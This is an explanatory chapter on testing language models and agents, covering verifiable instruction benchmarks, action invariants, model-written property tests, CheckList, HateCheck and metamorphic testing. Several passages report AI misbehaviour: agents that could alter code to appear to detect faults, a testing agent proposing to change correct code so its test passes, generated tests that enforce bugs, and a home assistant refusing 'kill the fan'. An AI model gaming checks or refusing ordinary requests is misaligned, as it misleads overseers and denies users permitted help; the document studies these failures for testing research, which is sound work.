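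This bound applies only to inputs drawn from the generator's distribution. In the insertion test, 100 passes gave a bound of 3% for the generator's mixture of mostly tiny lists. Only 19 of those lists had more than one item, and the same calculation gives a bound of about 15% for them. A user who inserts items into long lists has even less assurance, since the test hardly tried any.

The inputs must also be independent, which is harder to arrange for a language model than for a sorting function. Suppose a tester makes 3,000 prompts by inserting 100 different names into each of 30 templates. If the model's success depends on the template and not on the name, the tester has only 30 independent observations, and the bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%. Because the model's replies vary between runs, p here is an average over both the prompts and the model's random choices.

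### Formats and instructions that a program can check

Developers often need a language model's reply in a form that other software can read. They describe this form with a schema, which lists the required fields and the type of each. A schema for invoices might require a supplier's name, a list of items with prices, and a total. The developer can generate thousands of invoices and automatically check each reply against the schema. A stricter property is that the prices add up to the total, which would catch some misread numbers but not a misspelled supplier's name.

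The IFEval benchmark (Zhou et al., 2023) applies the same idea to instructions. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) describes it as having 541 prompts and 25 types of instruction that a program can verify, such as a word limit or a required keyword. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) also lists JSON format and capitalisation as examples, and reports one score for instructions and one for prompts. A model that follows two of the three instructions in a prompt gets two-thirds of the credit on the instruction score and none on the prompt score.

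Developers can train models to pass a fixed list of checks. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduced a successor to IFEval called IFBench, with 58 new types of constraint and 294 prompts, and found that most models overfit a small set of constraints and have trouble with new ones. A high IFEval score may therefore reflect practice on its 25 types more than a general ability to follow instructions. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) extends the approach to prompts with images, in Chinese and English. Its checking programs had to account for the language because some rules, such as those about capital letters, don't apply to Chinese.

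A reply can pass all these checks and still be false. If the instruction is to name the capital of Australia in one lower-case word, "sydney" satisfies both constraints, although the capital is Canberra. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* also acknowledges that many constraints in real requests have no easily verifiable ground truth, and that the constraints a program can verify sometimes seem contrived. People more often ask for a reply that is tactful or suitable for a ten-year-old than for one that uses a keyword exactly three times.

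*VerIF* (2025) gives some indication of how much code checks leave out. It trained a model to follow instructions, using both code checks and a model judge to decide which replies to reward. The trained model scored 84.5% on IFEval, which is graded by code, and 72.0% on CFBench, which is graded mainly by a model judge with a checklist. Removing the code checks from training lowered the IFEval score to 76.2% but made little difference on CFBench, where the model scored 73.0%. Removing the judge instead lowered the scores to 74.7% on IFEval and 59.0% on CFBench.

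### Invariants on an agent's actions

An agent can edit files, send emails and update databases, so a tester has to check what it does as well as what it writes. Suppose a user asks an agent to change the delivery address on one order. The tester copies the database before the run, compares it with the database afterwards, and requires every other record to be the same. If A is the set of records that the user asked the agent to change, the property is

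after(r) = before(r) for every record r outside A.

A property like this, which must hold however the agent does its task, is called an invariant. The tester doesn't need to know which steps the agent should take, so the same check works for any number of generated requests.

An agent that does nothing satisfies the invariant, so the tester needs a second property, that the order now has the new address. Comparing the two copies also misses an agent that deletes a record and then restores it, or one that emails the customer list to a stranger, so the tester has to check a log of the agent's actions too. The set A is also unclear when the request is vague. For example, "Tidy up my calendar" doesn't specify which appointments the agent may delete.

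In *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts*, Tufano, McClure and colleagues (2026) used an invariant of this type in an experiment at Google on agents that write software tests. The agents were allowed to change the test file and, if necessary, the build settings, but no other existing file. The researchers checked a record of each run and discarded any run that broke this rule, because an agent that altered the program could have introduced a fault and then appeared to detect it. The experiment does not measure how often agents break this rule.

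Measuring that would be expensive if violations are rare. The agents that Maaz and colleagues used to test Python packages cost an average of $5.87 per run in 2025. At that price, it would cost about $17,600 to do the 3,000 runs without a violation needed to bound the violation rate at 0.1%. Even that rate may be too high if it means one unwanted deletion in a thousand tasks.

### Properties that a model takes from the code

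Thinking of good properties is hard, which has long kept programmers from using the method. Language models can now do much of this work. Maaz and colleagues built an agent that reads a Python package, proposes properties, writes Hypothesis tests, runs them, and decides which failures are bugs. It produced 984 bug reports on 100 packages. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 reports, sampled from the 80% that a model had scored highest, and judged 56% of them valid (95% confidence interval 42% to 70%). One valid report was about NumPy, a widely used numerical library, which sometimes returned negative samples from a distribution with no negative values.

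The agent raised some false alarms because it could not tell a bug from a design choice. For example, it expected a function that computes the date of Easter to always return a Sunday, and reported that the function sometimes didn't for the Julian calendar. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because of the difference between calendar systems, though they agreed it was confusing.

Naziri and colleagues later applied the same method to harder targets, including databases and compilers, and filed 180 bug reports. Other people had already reported 44 of the bugs. Of the remaining 136 reports, maintainers had confirmed 65 and rejected 3, and the rest were awaiting a response. The documentation stated the property behind 78% of the tests, so the expected behaviour in most tests came from a source other than the code.

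The technique becomes circular when the model derives the rules from the code being tested, because it may write a test that passes only if the code is faulty. Many tools run this risk. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) reviewed 20 approaches to generating oracles with language models and found that 75% put the program under test in the prompt. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) asked a model to classify assertions, which are statements in a test about what the result should be. The model recognised correct assertions less accurately when the code it saw was buggy. In one case it rejected an assertion because the method was "expected" to return −2, a value it had worked out from the code.

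Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens. They took 145 past changes to three Python projects and introduced small faults that the projects' own tests did not detect. For each faulty version, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, wrote a test without seeing the correct code. The researchers then ran each test on the faulty and correct versions. A test enforces the fault if it passes only on the faulty version, and reveals the fault if it passes only on the correct one.

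| | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty versions with a generated test | 3,483 | 3,355 | 9,578 |
| Test enforces the fault | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Test reveals the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Test passes on both versions | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Test fails on both versions | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check for a missing component, so an ordinary call to the function raised an error. The generated test required that error. When a programmer fixes such a fault, the test fails and the fix looks like a mistake. Charoosaei and colleagues followed the tests that enforced faults through later changes to the projects, and between 83% and 91% still enforced them at the end.

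The procedure accounts for part of the imbalance. The model had up to six turns to produce a test that passed on the faulty code, which favored revising any test that revealed the fault. Existing tools work the same way, however, and discard tests that still fail. Of the tests that passed on the faulty code, which such a tool would keep, 21% enforced the fault in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas. These tests mostly check particular examples, but a general property drawn from the same faulty code could also enforce the fault.

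### Properties that a model takes from the specification

The obvious remedy is to derive the properties from a description of what the program should do. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) tested how much this helps on eight small programming tasks. Two Claude models wrote 48 programs from short descriptions, and a hidden set of hand-written tests found 30 of them faulty. One of the models then wrote tests from different kinds of information, without using the code.

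| What the test writer received | Faulty programs detected |
|---|---|
| Short description, with instructions to plan the cases first | 2 of 30 |
| Short description, with instructions to try edge cases | 18 of 30 |
| Short description, with instructions to write properties for random inputs | 28 of 30 |
| Full specification as a paragraph | 27 of 30 |
| Full specification as a list of rules, with one test per rule | 30 of 30 |

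The property-based tests did nearly as well as the list of rules, but 2 of the 15 sets of properties rejected a correct program. Both required the Roman numeral IIII to cause an error, a rule the model had made up.

The comparison somewhat favours the full specification, because the short descriptions left out some of its requirements that the hidden tests checked, and the other test writers had to guess them. The experiment therefore shows the value of knowing the requirements more than the danger of reading the code. When Haeri and Ghelichi removed the rules about invalid inputs from the specification, the tests detected only 6 of the 30 faulty programs. When they instead added a wrong rule that described the bug as correct behaviour, the tests still detected all 30, but 15 of 87 tests now expected the wrong result.

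*Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared specification and code more directly as sources of properties, using 25 applications that coding agents had built from written requirements. One testing agent wrote its first properties from the requirements before it opened the code, then used the code to look for inputs that might violate them. The other agent saw only the code. The first wrote 566 tests and found 126 apparent bugs, while the second wrote 1,384 tests and found 113, only 70 of which the first also found.

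The bugs that each agent found and the other missed tended to be of different kinds. The requirements for a photo-sharing application included a rule that following a public account takes effect immediately. The first agent tested this rule from six starting points and found that it failed from one of them. If a user had asked to follow a private account that later became public, a new attempt to follow it stayed pending. The agent that read only the code was better at finding inputs that the program handled badly. For example, it found a bug that a requirements document would be unlikely to mention, in which an events application checked a username in one form and stored it in another, so some members could not log in.

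One bug that both agents found shows the danger of testing code without an outside standard. A chat application applied its rule for removing members in two places, which handled members of equal rank differently. The requirements allowed members to remove others of equal rank. The agent that had read only the code proposed changing the correct part to match the faulty one, which would have made its test pass even though the application violated the requirements.

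These counts depend on a model's judgement, because nobody knows the true number of bugs in the applications. Claude Opus 5 ran both testing agents and decided which failures were real bugs, although it did not know which agent had written which test. The researchers checked 25 of the bugs by hand and agreed with every verdict, but by the calculation given earlier, the error rate could still be about 11%. The agents' instructions also differed in other ways, so the source of the properties may not explain the whole difference between their counts.

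Asking a model to write a specification first is a weaker remedy if the model has to infer it from the code. Tufano and colleagues tried this on 90 past bugs at Google. Their agent specified what each function requires and guarantees before writing any tests, and it detected 63.2% of the bugs, 9.8 percentage points more than an agent that wrote tests straight away. The result suggests that stating expectations first helps a model think of more cases. But both agents worked from the corrected code, and the researchers then ran the tests on the old, faulty version, so the experiment can't show whether the model would have copied a bug into its specification.

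Written requirements give less protection when related models write the program and its tests, because the models may misread the requirements in the same way. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from the same family as the tester, wrote at least one of the applications that Shukla and colleagues tested.

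## Behavioural checklists for language models

A behavioural checklist organises many expectations about how a model should handle particular kinds of sentence, and gives short examples for each. For example, a model should not treat "the food is not poor" as a complaint. Such expectations are easier to state than general rules about language, few of which are as general as the rule that a sorting program must return its items in order.

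*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method as CheckList, applying ideas from software testing to natural language processing. The paper won the best overall paper award at that year's ACL, a leading conference in the field. Researchers usually trained a model on part of a dataset and reported its accuracy on the rest. Ribeiro and colleagues objected that the held-back part often contains the same biases as the training part, and that a single accuracy figure doesn't show where a model fails.

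### The grid

A CheckList grid has a row for each capability, such as handling negation, names, time or coreference (working out who a word like "she" refers to), and a column for each of three types of test. Let f(x) be the model's label for input x, s(x) its score for how positive x is, and x′ a changed version of x.

- Minimum functionality test: the tester writes a simple input with a known answer y and checks that f(x) = y.
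- Invariance test: the tester makes a change that shouldn't matter and checks that f(x′) = f(x).
- Directional expectation test: the tester makes a change that should push the output one way. After adding a complaint, for example, s(x′) should not be higher than s(x).

Here is a small grid for a sentiment classifier, a program that labels text as positive, negative or neutral.

| Capability | Minimum functionality | Invariance | Directional |
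|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "The soup was not good" is negative | Replace "was not" with "wasn't" | Add "I would not come back": the score must not rise |
| Names | "Maria loved the soup" is positive | Replace "Maria" with "Anna" | (none) |
| Time | "I used to hate this café, but now I love it" is positive | Replace "on Monday" with "on Tuesday" | Add "It has got worse since": the score must not rise |

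Only minimum functionality tests need labels. Invariance and directional tests are metamorphic relations, so the tester can run them on any unlabelled text. In some directional tests, the change itself determines the correct label. For example, if two questions are about the population of England and the tester replaces "England" with "Turkey" in one of them, they cannot be duplicates, whatever the model predicted for the original pair.

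To allow for small changes in the output, Ribeiro and colleagues counted an invariance violation only if the label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1. They applied the same margin to directional tests on sentiment.

The tester can fill the first cell of the grid by writing the template "The {thing} was not {adjective}", with five things (soup, coffee, service, room, music) and four adjectives (good, great, pleasant, impressive). This gives 5 × 4 = 20 sentences, and the tester can label them all negative with a single decision. Suppose the classifier mislabels all five sentences with "pleasant", as well as "The music was not impressive". Its failure rate is 6/20, or 30%.

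The CheckList software used the language model RoBERTa to suggest words for the gaps in a template. For "I really ___ the flight", it suggested "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", which the tester then sorted into positive and negative lists.

### Results on models of 2019

In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment classifiers sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon, along with two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained on film reviews. The table gives failure rates in per cent.

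| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor" is not negative | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" is not negative | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it" is positive | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| Changing a place name leaves the label alone | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
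| Adding "You are lame" doesn't raise the score | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

Ribeiro and colleagues chose to print tests with high failure rates, so these figures are not averages over all their tests. The gap between these results and benchmark scores is still large. BERT was right on 91.5% of the benchmark sentences that contained a negation, yet it failed 84.8% of the tests in the second row. Benchmark sentences probably contain other clues to the sentiment that templates leave out.

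The same thing happened on other tasks. BERT and RoBERTa had beaten human accuracy at recognising duplicate questions, but when two questions differed only in "before" and "after", such as "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" and "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?", BERT treated them as duplicates 98% of the time. A larger BERT scored 93.2 out of 100 on a reading benchmark but failed every test of the form "Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor. Who is not an actor?" These were the models of 2019, and their failure rates do not carry over to current ones.

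Ribeiro and colleagues also wanted to know whether the method would help people who already tested carefully. They spent about five hours with the Microsoft team behind the classifier in the table, which already had its own benchmarks for negation and emojis. The team thought of roughly 30 tests and had time to implement about 20. Some covered cases the researchers had missed, such as hashtags like "#IHateYou" and the implied negation in "I wish it was good". The team found many bugs it hadn't known about, but the paper gives no count, and the researchers didn't compare the session with five hours of the team's usual testing.

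In the user study, eighteen people with experience in language processing had two hours, including instructions, to test how well BERT detects duplicate questions. A third of them, the comparison group, got no guidance, a third got the list of capabilities, and a third got the list and the template tools. All of them wrote only minimum functionality tests.

| Average per person | No guidance | List | List and templates |
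|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs rated at least "worth investigating and fixing" | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the increase in bugs found came with the list alone. Templates increased the number of test cases about fortyfold but added less than one bug per person, a difference within the spread of the results. Participants rated their own bugs, but a new rater gave nearly the same totals. With six people in each group, these effect sizes are rough. The list may also have been unusually helpful because the researchers had already found that this model failed on many of the capabilities listed.

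### HateCheck

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a full test suite for one task, detecting hate speech. They collected 59 candidate behaviours from earlier research and interviews with 21 staff at organisations that work on online hate, and kept 29. Eighteen cover ways of expressing hate, and the other eleven cover harmless text that resembles it. For example, the suite pairs "I hate immigrants" with "I love immigrants", and a model that reacts to keywords will get one of each such pair wrong.

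The researchers also checked their own labels by having five trained annotators read each of the 3,901 cases. They dropped any case on which fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label, along with every other case from the same template, which left 3,728. They had already excluded humour because people disagree about which jokes are hateful. A suite of this kind can therefore cover only cases where the ground truth is clear, although developers often need an oracle most for the disputed ones.

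Perspective, a moderation tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, correctly labelled 89.5% of the hateful cases but only 48.2% of the harmless ones. It correctly labelled 3.8% of sentences that negate hate, such as "No [group] deserves to die", and fewer than one in five of those that quote or mention hateful remarks to condemn them. SiftNinja, another commercial tool, correctly labelled 9.0% of the hateful cases and 86.6% of the harmless ones. Perspective would have looked close to reliable if the suite had contained only hateful text.

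*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the suite to ten more languages. It dropped the tests for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages had no direct equivalent. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) provides similar tests for Southeast Asian languages with little training data.

### Tests that a model proposes and a person filters

Thinking of tests is slow, so Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, used the large language model GPT-3 to propose them in a tool called AdaTest. The user starts with a few tests on a topic. GPT-3 generates dozens of similar ones, the tool runs them on the model under test, and the user sees those that fail or come closest to failing. The user keeps the valid ones, which go into the next prompt, so the proposals move towards the model's faults. One user began with "This is not good",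 which a sentiment classifier gave no chance of being positive. After several rounds, the tool had found "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the classifier called positive with 94% confidence.

Ten experts tested two models with AdaTest and with CheckList, for eight minutes per task, and found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. In another study, 24 people without technical training looked for harmless political statements that Perspective would label toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as with an interface where they typed their own examples. Some of that gain may come from practice, because they always used AdaTest second. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice accounts for no more than a factor of 2.5.

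The person is still the oracle in this arrangement and may not know the answer either. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) describes AdaTest++, a later version that added a "Not sure" button and a visible tree of the topics already explored.

### Checklists for current models and agents

In *Test It Before You Trust It*, Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on CheckList's capabilities. They altered 50 chat messages and 50 yes/no questions, mostly by hand, and checked whether the answers stayed the same or changed as expected. With no worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o passed 84% to 88% of the sentiment tests in each category, and Gemini passed 74% to 90%. Negation in questions was harder, with pass rates of 66% and 60%. The rates rose to 84% and 64% when the prompt included background facts.

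With 50 items, a pass rate of 84% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 71% to 92%, so most differences between the two models could be due to chance. Some of the failures are also doubtful. The stated rule is that negation should reverse or adjust the answer, but one example changes "common" to "not uncommon", which doesn't change the right answer. In another case, GPT-4o changed its answer when "Chief Justice" became "female Chief Justice" in a question about seating every holder of the office on a Boeing 737. No woman had held the office, so the new question has no straightforward answer. A much larger trial, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), reported an average violation rate of 18% for text relations.

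For agents, the rows of the grid can be the rules of a company's policy. *AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested customer-service agents on both sides of each rule, much as HateCheck pairs hateful and harmless text. If a bank requires two proofs of identity before it raises a card limit, one test supplies both and another supplies only one. A model extracts the rules from the agent's replies in trial conversations, then combines them with instructions such as "omit one required input". In one experiment, 126 rules and 91 instructions made 11,466 combinations. A run could try only 400, so an algorithm chose combinations based on the results of earlier ones.

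Lin and colleagues planted eight policy faults in an airline agent and eight in a retail agent. Their tests detected all eight airline faults and four of the retail faults. An earlier method, AgentEval, detected five airline faults and two retail faults, but it used fewer than a third as many tests, so the higher detection rate could be due to better tests, more tests, or both.

### Limits of a suite

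Template sentences are short and uniform, unlike much of what people write. Automatic edits can also cause false alarms by producing unnatural sentences (*AEON*, 2022). Ribeiro and colleagues partly avoided these problems by running their invariance and directional tests on real tweets to airlines. Röttger and colleagues let annotators flag unrealistic cases, and no two annotators flagged the same case. This suggests that people could plausibly write such sentences, but it doesn't show how often they do.

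Artificial tests can still reveal failures that matter in use. In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026), an assistant that controls lights and air conditioning refused a request that ended with "kill the fan", probably because "kill" looked malicious. An expert who reviewed the study's failure types considered them all realistic.

A more serious limit is that a grid contains only what its designers thought of. Microsoft's classifier failed 4% of CheckList's own tests of clearly positive sentences and 0% of its tests of negated positive ones, but AdaTest users later found many failures on the same topics. For example, the classifier handled "I really liked this place" correctly but called "I really like this place" neutral. Another team had used CheckList to test whether a program could spot tasks in emails, and had replaced names with other names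 but not with "I". The program failed on that change when tested with AdaTest. Röttger and colleagues therefore claim only that a good result rules out a particular weakness, and they recommend using a suite alongside real data.

Failure rates also depend on the templates. If the tester in the soup example had left out "pleasant", the rate would have been 1/15, or about 7%, for the same classifier. Overall scores depend on the mix of tests. Perspective scored 76.6% on HateCheck, but it would have scored about 69% if the suite had given hateful and harmless text equal weight. The failure rate for a single test is useful for comparing models on identical cases, but it does not estimate how often a user will encounter the fault.

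CheckList and HateCheck are both public, so their sentences can end up in a model's training data, and training on them can harm the model. Ribeiro and Lundberg trained a model that detects duplicate questions on CheckList examples from six topics it had failed. This often fixed its failures on those topics but caused new ones on others, and accuracy on a harder outside dataset fell from 44.4% to 32.9%. Training on AdaTest examples, collected over several rounds of fixing and retesting, raised it to 53.8%. On sentiment, training on CheckList examples helped slightly. A tester can refill the templates with new words, but a model may have learned the pattern itself, as happened with IFEval's 25 types of instruction. New tests are a better defence, and AdaTest makes them easier to write.

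### Omissions when a model writes the tests

A language model that proposes tests may leave out the cases it doesn't understand, which makes it circular to have a model write its own tests. For example, a model that has not learned that "sick" can be praise is unlikely to write "that set was sick" when a tester asks it for enthusiastic comments about a concert. A suite it writes for itself will probably lack this test, which it would fail. Having a person filter out bad tests does not add the missing ones.

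There is little direct evidence for this. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) tested a model that its developers had debugged with AdaTest until failures became hard to find, and found about five more kinds of bug in each concept. The earlier tests therefore had gaps. But the new tool, CoDev, used GPT-3 like AdaTest, which suggests that GPT-3 could write the missing cases and that the earlier search had not reached them.

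CheckList had a mild form of the problem from the start, because RoBERTa suggested words for some tests and was also one of the models tested. This gave RoBERTa no visible advantage. On a test of duplicate questions that used its word suggestions, RoBERTa failed 32.8% of the time, compared with 30.0% for BERT.

Models can also add expectations that nobody specified. Lin and colleagues found that 22% to 36% of AgentEval's tests expected behaviour, such as asking for a missing value, that followed only from a model's general knowledge and not from the agent's instructions, tools or documents. Their own method avoids much of this by taking the rules from what the agent says, but it assumes that the agent usually follows its policy. If an agent consistently tells customers that they have 60 days to return an item when the policy allows 30, the method will extract 60 days as the rule and the agent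 will pass.

Testers can reduce these omissions by asking people who know the task which cases to include, as Röttger and colleagues did in their interviews. The choice of people matters. In the study of political statements, progressives and conservatives each wrote tests for both sides. Reviewers then judged whether they might post the statements written for their own side, and they were about twice as likely to accept a statement when its writer shared their politics.

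## Metamorphic tests of language models, and how many violations are real

A metamorphic test on text has to rewrite the source input so that its meaning stays the same or changes as intended, then use a comparator to decide whether the two answers agree. The equivalent steps were exact for the sine program, but either can go wrong with text, so a violation may come from a fault in the model or a fault in the test.

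*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) describes a tool that automates both steps. In one example, GPT-4o had to answer a question using only a short passage, or reply "unknown". The passage gave "cirque" as the name for the area in which a glacier forms, and the question was which geological features glaciers form. GPT-4o replied "unknown", but when the tool added spaces to the text, it replied "cirque". Cho and colleagues consider "unknown" correct, although glaciers do carve cirques. Whichever answer is right, extra spaces can't change it, so the difference is a violation.

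The tool rewrites the text but not the instructions. If i is the original text, i′ the rewritten text and p the instructions, a relation that requires equal answers is f(i, p) = f(i′, p). If the instructions changed as well, the tester could not tell which change affected the answer.

### Errors in the rewriting

One common relation is that a spelling mistake should not change the answer. A language model asked to misspell a word in "What is the capital of Chile?" produced "What is the apitpul of Chile?" Few people would recognise the word, so a different answer from the model being tested does not show that it made a mistake, and the violation is a false alarm.

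Racharak and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash whether the United States Military Academy would reject an applicant with multiple sclerosis, and it answered yes. When they changed "sclerosis" to "scleorsis", it answered no. Most readers would understand both versions, so this violation looks real. Another of their examples changed "tired" in "I'm so tired" to "tried", which is a different word.

A rewrite can also change too little. Some relations require the answer to change when the tester removes keywords from a text, but the correct answer stays the same if another sentence gives the same information.

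Whether a rewrite is valid can depend on the task. Changing "tallest building" to "highest building" should not affect the answer to a question, but changing "The movie was great" to "The movie was superb" may reasonably raise a sentiment score. Zheng and colleagues change "good" to "excellent" in a similar example, but require only that the label stay positive. The same substitution can therefore be valid when a program outputs labels but not when it outputs scores.

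*METAL* (Hyun, Guo and Babar, 2023) presented an early framework with 13 ways to alter a text, which the researchers used to test Google's PaLM, ChatGPT and Llama 2 on six tasks. It classed removing sentences as preserving meaning, which is true only if the sentences didn't matter. Hyun and colleagues objected that earlier researchers had counted how often a change altered the output without considering the quality of the change, so a rewrite that destroyed the meaning would look very effective. Their own measures also accounted for the similarity of the texts, but they did not check by hand how many violations were real.

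### Errors in the comparison

The comparator is simplest when the model chooses from a few labels, because the tester can require an exact match. For numerical scores, LLMORPH allows a difference of 0.1. For free text, which is harder to compare, it uses a small language model to turn each answer into a list of numbers and calculates how similar the two lists are. The similarity must be at least 0.8 if the relation requires the same answer and no more than 0.4 if it requires a different one, so two answers with a similarity of 0.6 would violate either relation.

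The comparator can report a violation when both answers are correct. For example, a model might be asked how Charles I and Charles II were related, and answer "son" for the source input and "successor" for the follow-up input. Charles II was both, but the words are not similar enough to count as the same answer. The comparator also had trouble matching "unknown" with a longer reply that meant the same thing.

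It can also make the opposite mistake and accept two answers that differ in one important word. Zheng and colleagues describe a test of the databases that many question-answering systems use to find relevant text. These databases also match sentences by comparing lists of numbers, and in the test they often matched sentences with similar structures but different meanings.

Some outputs allow a better comparison. If a model turns a question into a database query, the tester can rephrase the question to get a second query, then run both and check whether they return the same data. This works even though the two queries may look quite different.

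### Results for 36 relations

The same three researchers used LLMORPH for the large trial in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. They first searched 1,024 papers and found 44 that defined relations for language tasks, the earliest from 2018. From these they collected 191 relations for 24 tasks. Most of the relations require the two answers to be the same.

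The study implemented 36 metamorphic relations and applied them to four tasks: answering questions about a passage, scoring sentiment, naming the relationship between two people or things in a text, and natural language inference. In natural language inference, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Each task used 1,000 source inputs from public datasets.

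The three models, all now old, were a November 2023 version of GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and Hermes 2, a fine-tuned version of the open model Mixtral 8x7B. The researchers report 561,267 test groups, each consisting of a source input and its follow-up inputs, although the groups in their results tables add up to 549,548. The relations failed in 18% of groups on average. The failure rate was 14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama and 21% for Hermes 2.

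The rates varied much more between relations than between models, from 0% to 80%.

| Change to the input | Required answer | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Link two inferences into a chain | Not "contradiction" | 0% |
| No change | Same | 10% |
| Change the capital letters | Same | 10% |
| Add spaces | Same | 12% |
| Paraphrase | Same | 17% |
| Misspell a word | Same | 20% |
| Replace words with their opposites | Different | 27% |
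| Remove keywords | Different | 39% |
| Swap two names in a one-way relationship | Opposite | 80% |

The first relation applies when sentence A implies B and B implies C. It is easy to satisfy because it requires only that the model not call A and C contradictory. The last relation is much more demanding. If a model describes Anna as Ben's mother, it should describe Ben as Anna's child when the tester asks about them in the reverse order. The researchers list this relation among those with a high violation rate and few false alarms.

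### Comparing the relations with labels

The datasets were labeled, so the researchers also checked whether each source answer was correct. They combined this result with the result of checking the metamorphic relation.

| | Source answer correct | Source answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

These figures add up to 101% because of rounding. The source answer was wrong in 37% of groups, and the relation failed in 10%, so the relations flagged only about 27% of the wrong source answers (10/37). In the other cases, the model usually made the same mistake twice or two mistakes that happened to fit the relation.

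A violation is also weak evidence that the source answer is wrong. The source answer was wrong in about 48% of violations (10/21), compared with 37% of all groups. The follow-up answer or the test may be at fault instead.

The task of naming relationships distorts these totals. In that task, 87% of the source answers did not match the labels, probably in part because the comparison allowed only one right answer when several were acceptable. The metamorphic relations flagged about a third of these supposedly wrong answers, compared with only 28% of those for sentiment, 21% for inference and 13% for questions about a passage. These shares are approximate because they come from rounded figures.

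In 11% of groups, a relation failed even though the source answer was correct, and the researchers describe these failures as faults that the labels missed. Some are certainly false alarms. Others are real faults, but a tester with labels could have found many of them too. If the rewrite kept the meaning, the source input's label is also correct for the follow-up input, so the tester could have checked both answers against it. The gain in those cases comes from trying another input, as it did with the old benchmark programs in the Siemens suite. The relation's advantage is that it works on unlabelled text.

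### How many violations were real

The researchers then checked a sample of violations by hand, dividing the work among themselves. They chose three violations from each combination of model, task and relation where possible. They give the sample size as 967 in some places and 937 in another. About 62% of the sampled violations were real faults.

If that share applied to all violations, about 11% of the test groups (62% of 18%) would have revealed a real fault. This is a rough guess, because the sample gave every combination equal weight, however many violations it produced. Only one person seems to have reviewed each violation, so it is unclear how often a second reviewer would have disagreed.

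Cho and colleagues report that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and task. The most common cause was a rewrite that changed the meaning too much or too little. When the task was to answer questions about a passage, 31% of the false alarms arose because the comparator treated different ways of saying that the answer was unknown as different answers. When the task was to name relationships, 24% arose because both answers were right, as with "son" and "successor". Natural language inference had no comparison errors, because the comparator only had to match one of three labels.

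The researchers consider their false-alarm rate of 38% comparable to those of earlier studies on language software. That seems generous, because only two of the 15 studies they list reported a rate above 38%, even using the highest figure from studies that give a range for different experiments.

A 38% rate is tolerable if a person will check each violation anyway. The researchers suggest using relations to choose which inputs to label, so that people spend their time on inputs where the model is more likely to have a problem. Violations would be a poor basis for rejecting a model automatically, since more than a third of them would be mistakes in the test.

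### Disagreement by chance

A model can also violate a relation because its answers vary at random. Suppose it gives label A with probability p and label B otherwise, and the rewrite has no effect on it. The probability of A followed by B is p(1 − p), and the probability of B followed by A is the same, so the two answers disagree with probability

2p(1 − p).

At p = 0.9, a fairly consistent model that is unaffected by the rewrite would still violate the relation in 18% of tests. The rate falls to 9.5% at p = 0.95 and to about 2% at p = 0.99.

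The tester can reduce this problem by running each input several times and comparing the most common answers. With five runs per input and p = 0.9, the most common answers disagree only 1.7% of the time. Repeating runs takes five times as much computation in this case, and it can hide a real effect. If a rewrite lowers the probability of A from 0.9 to 0.6, A will usually remain the most common answer, but someone who asks once is much more likely to get B than before.

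A same-input baseline can detect such an effect. The tester runs the source input twice and the follow-up input twice, and measures how often each disagrees with itself. Let q be the probability of A for the follow-up input. The source and follow-up answers disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), while the average of the two baselines is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Subtracting the second from the first leaves

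(p − q)².

The difference is zero only if the rewrite doesn't change the probability. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, the source and follow-up answers disagree 42% of the time. The baselines are 18% for the source and 48% for the follow-up. Subtracting their average, 33%, leaves 9%, which equals (p − q)². Subtracting only the source baseline would leave 24% and exaggerate the effect.

To estimate these rates for a single pair of inputs, the tester needs many runs. Averaging over many pairs needs fewer runs of each, but it shows only whether a type of rewrite tends to matter, not which pairs it affected. Hyun and colleagues included repetition as a separate test in their framework, requiring a model to give consistent answers to the same input.

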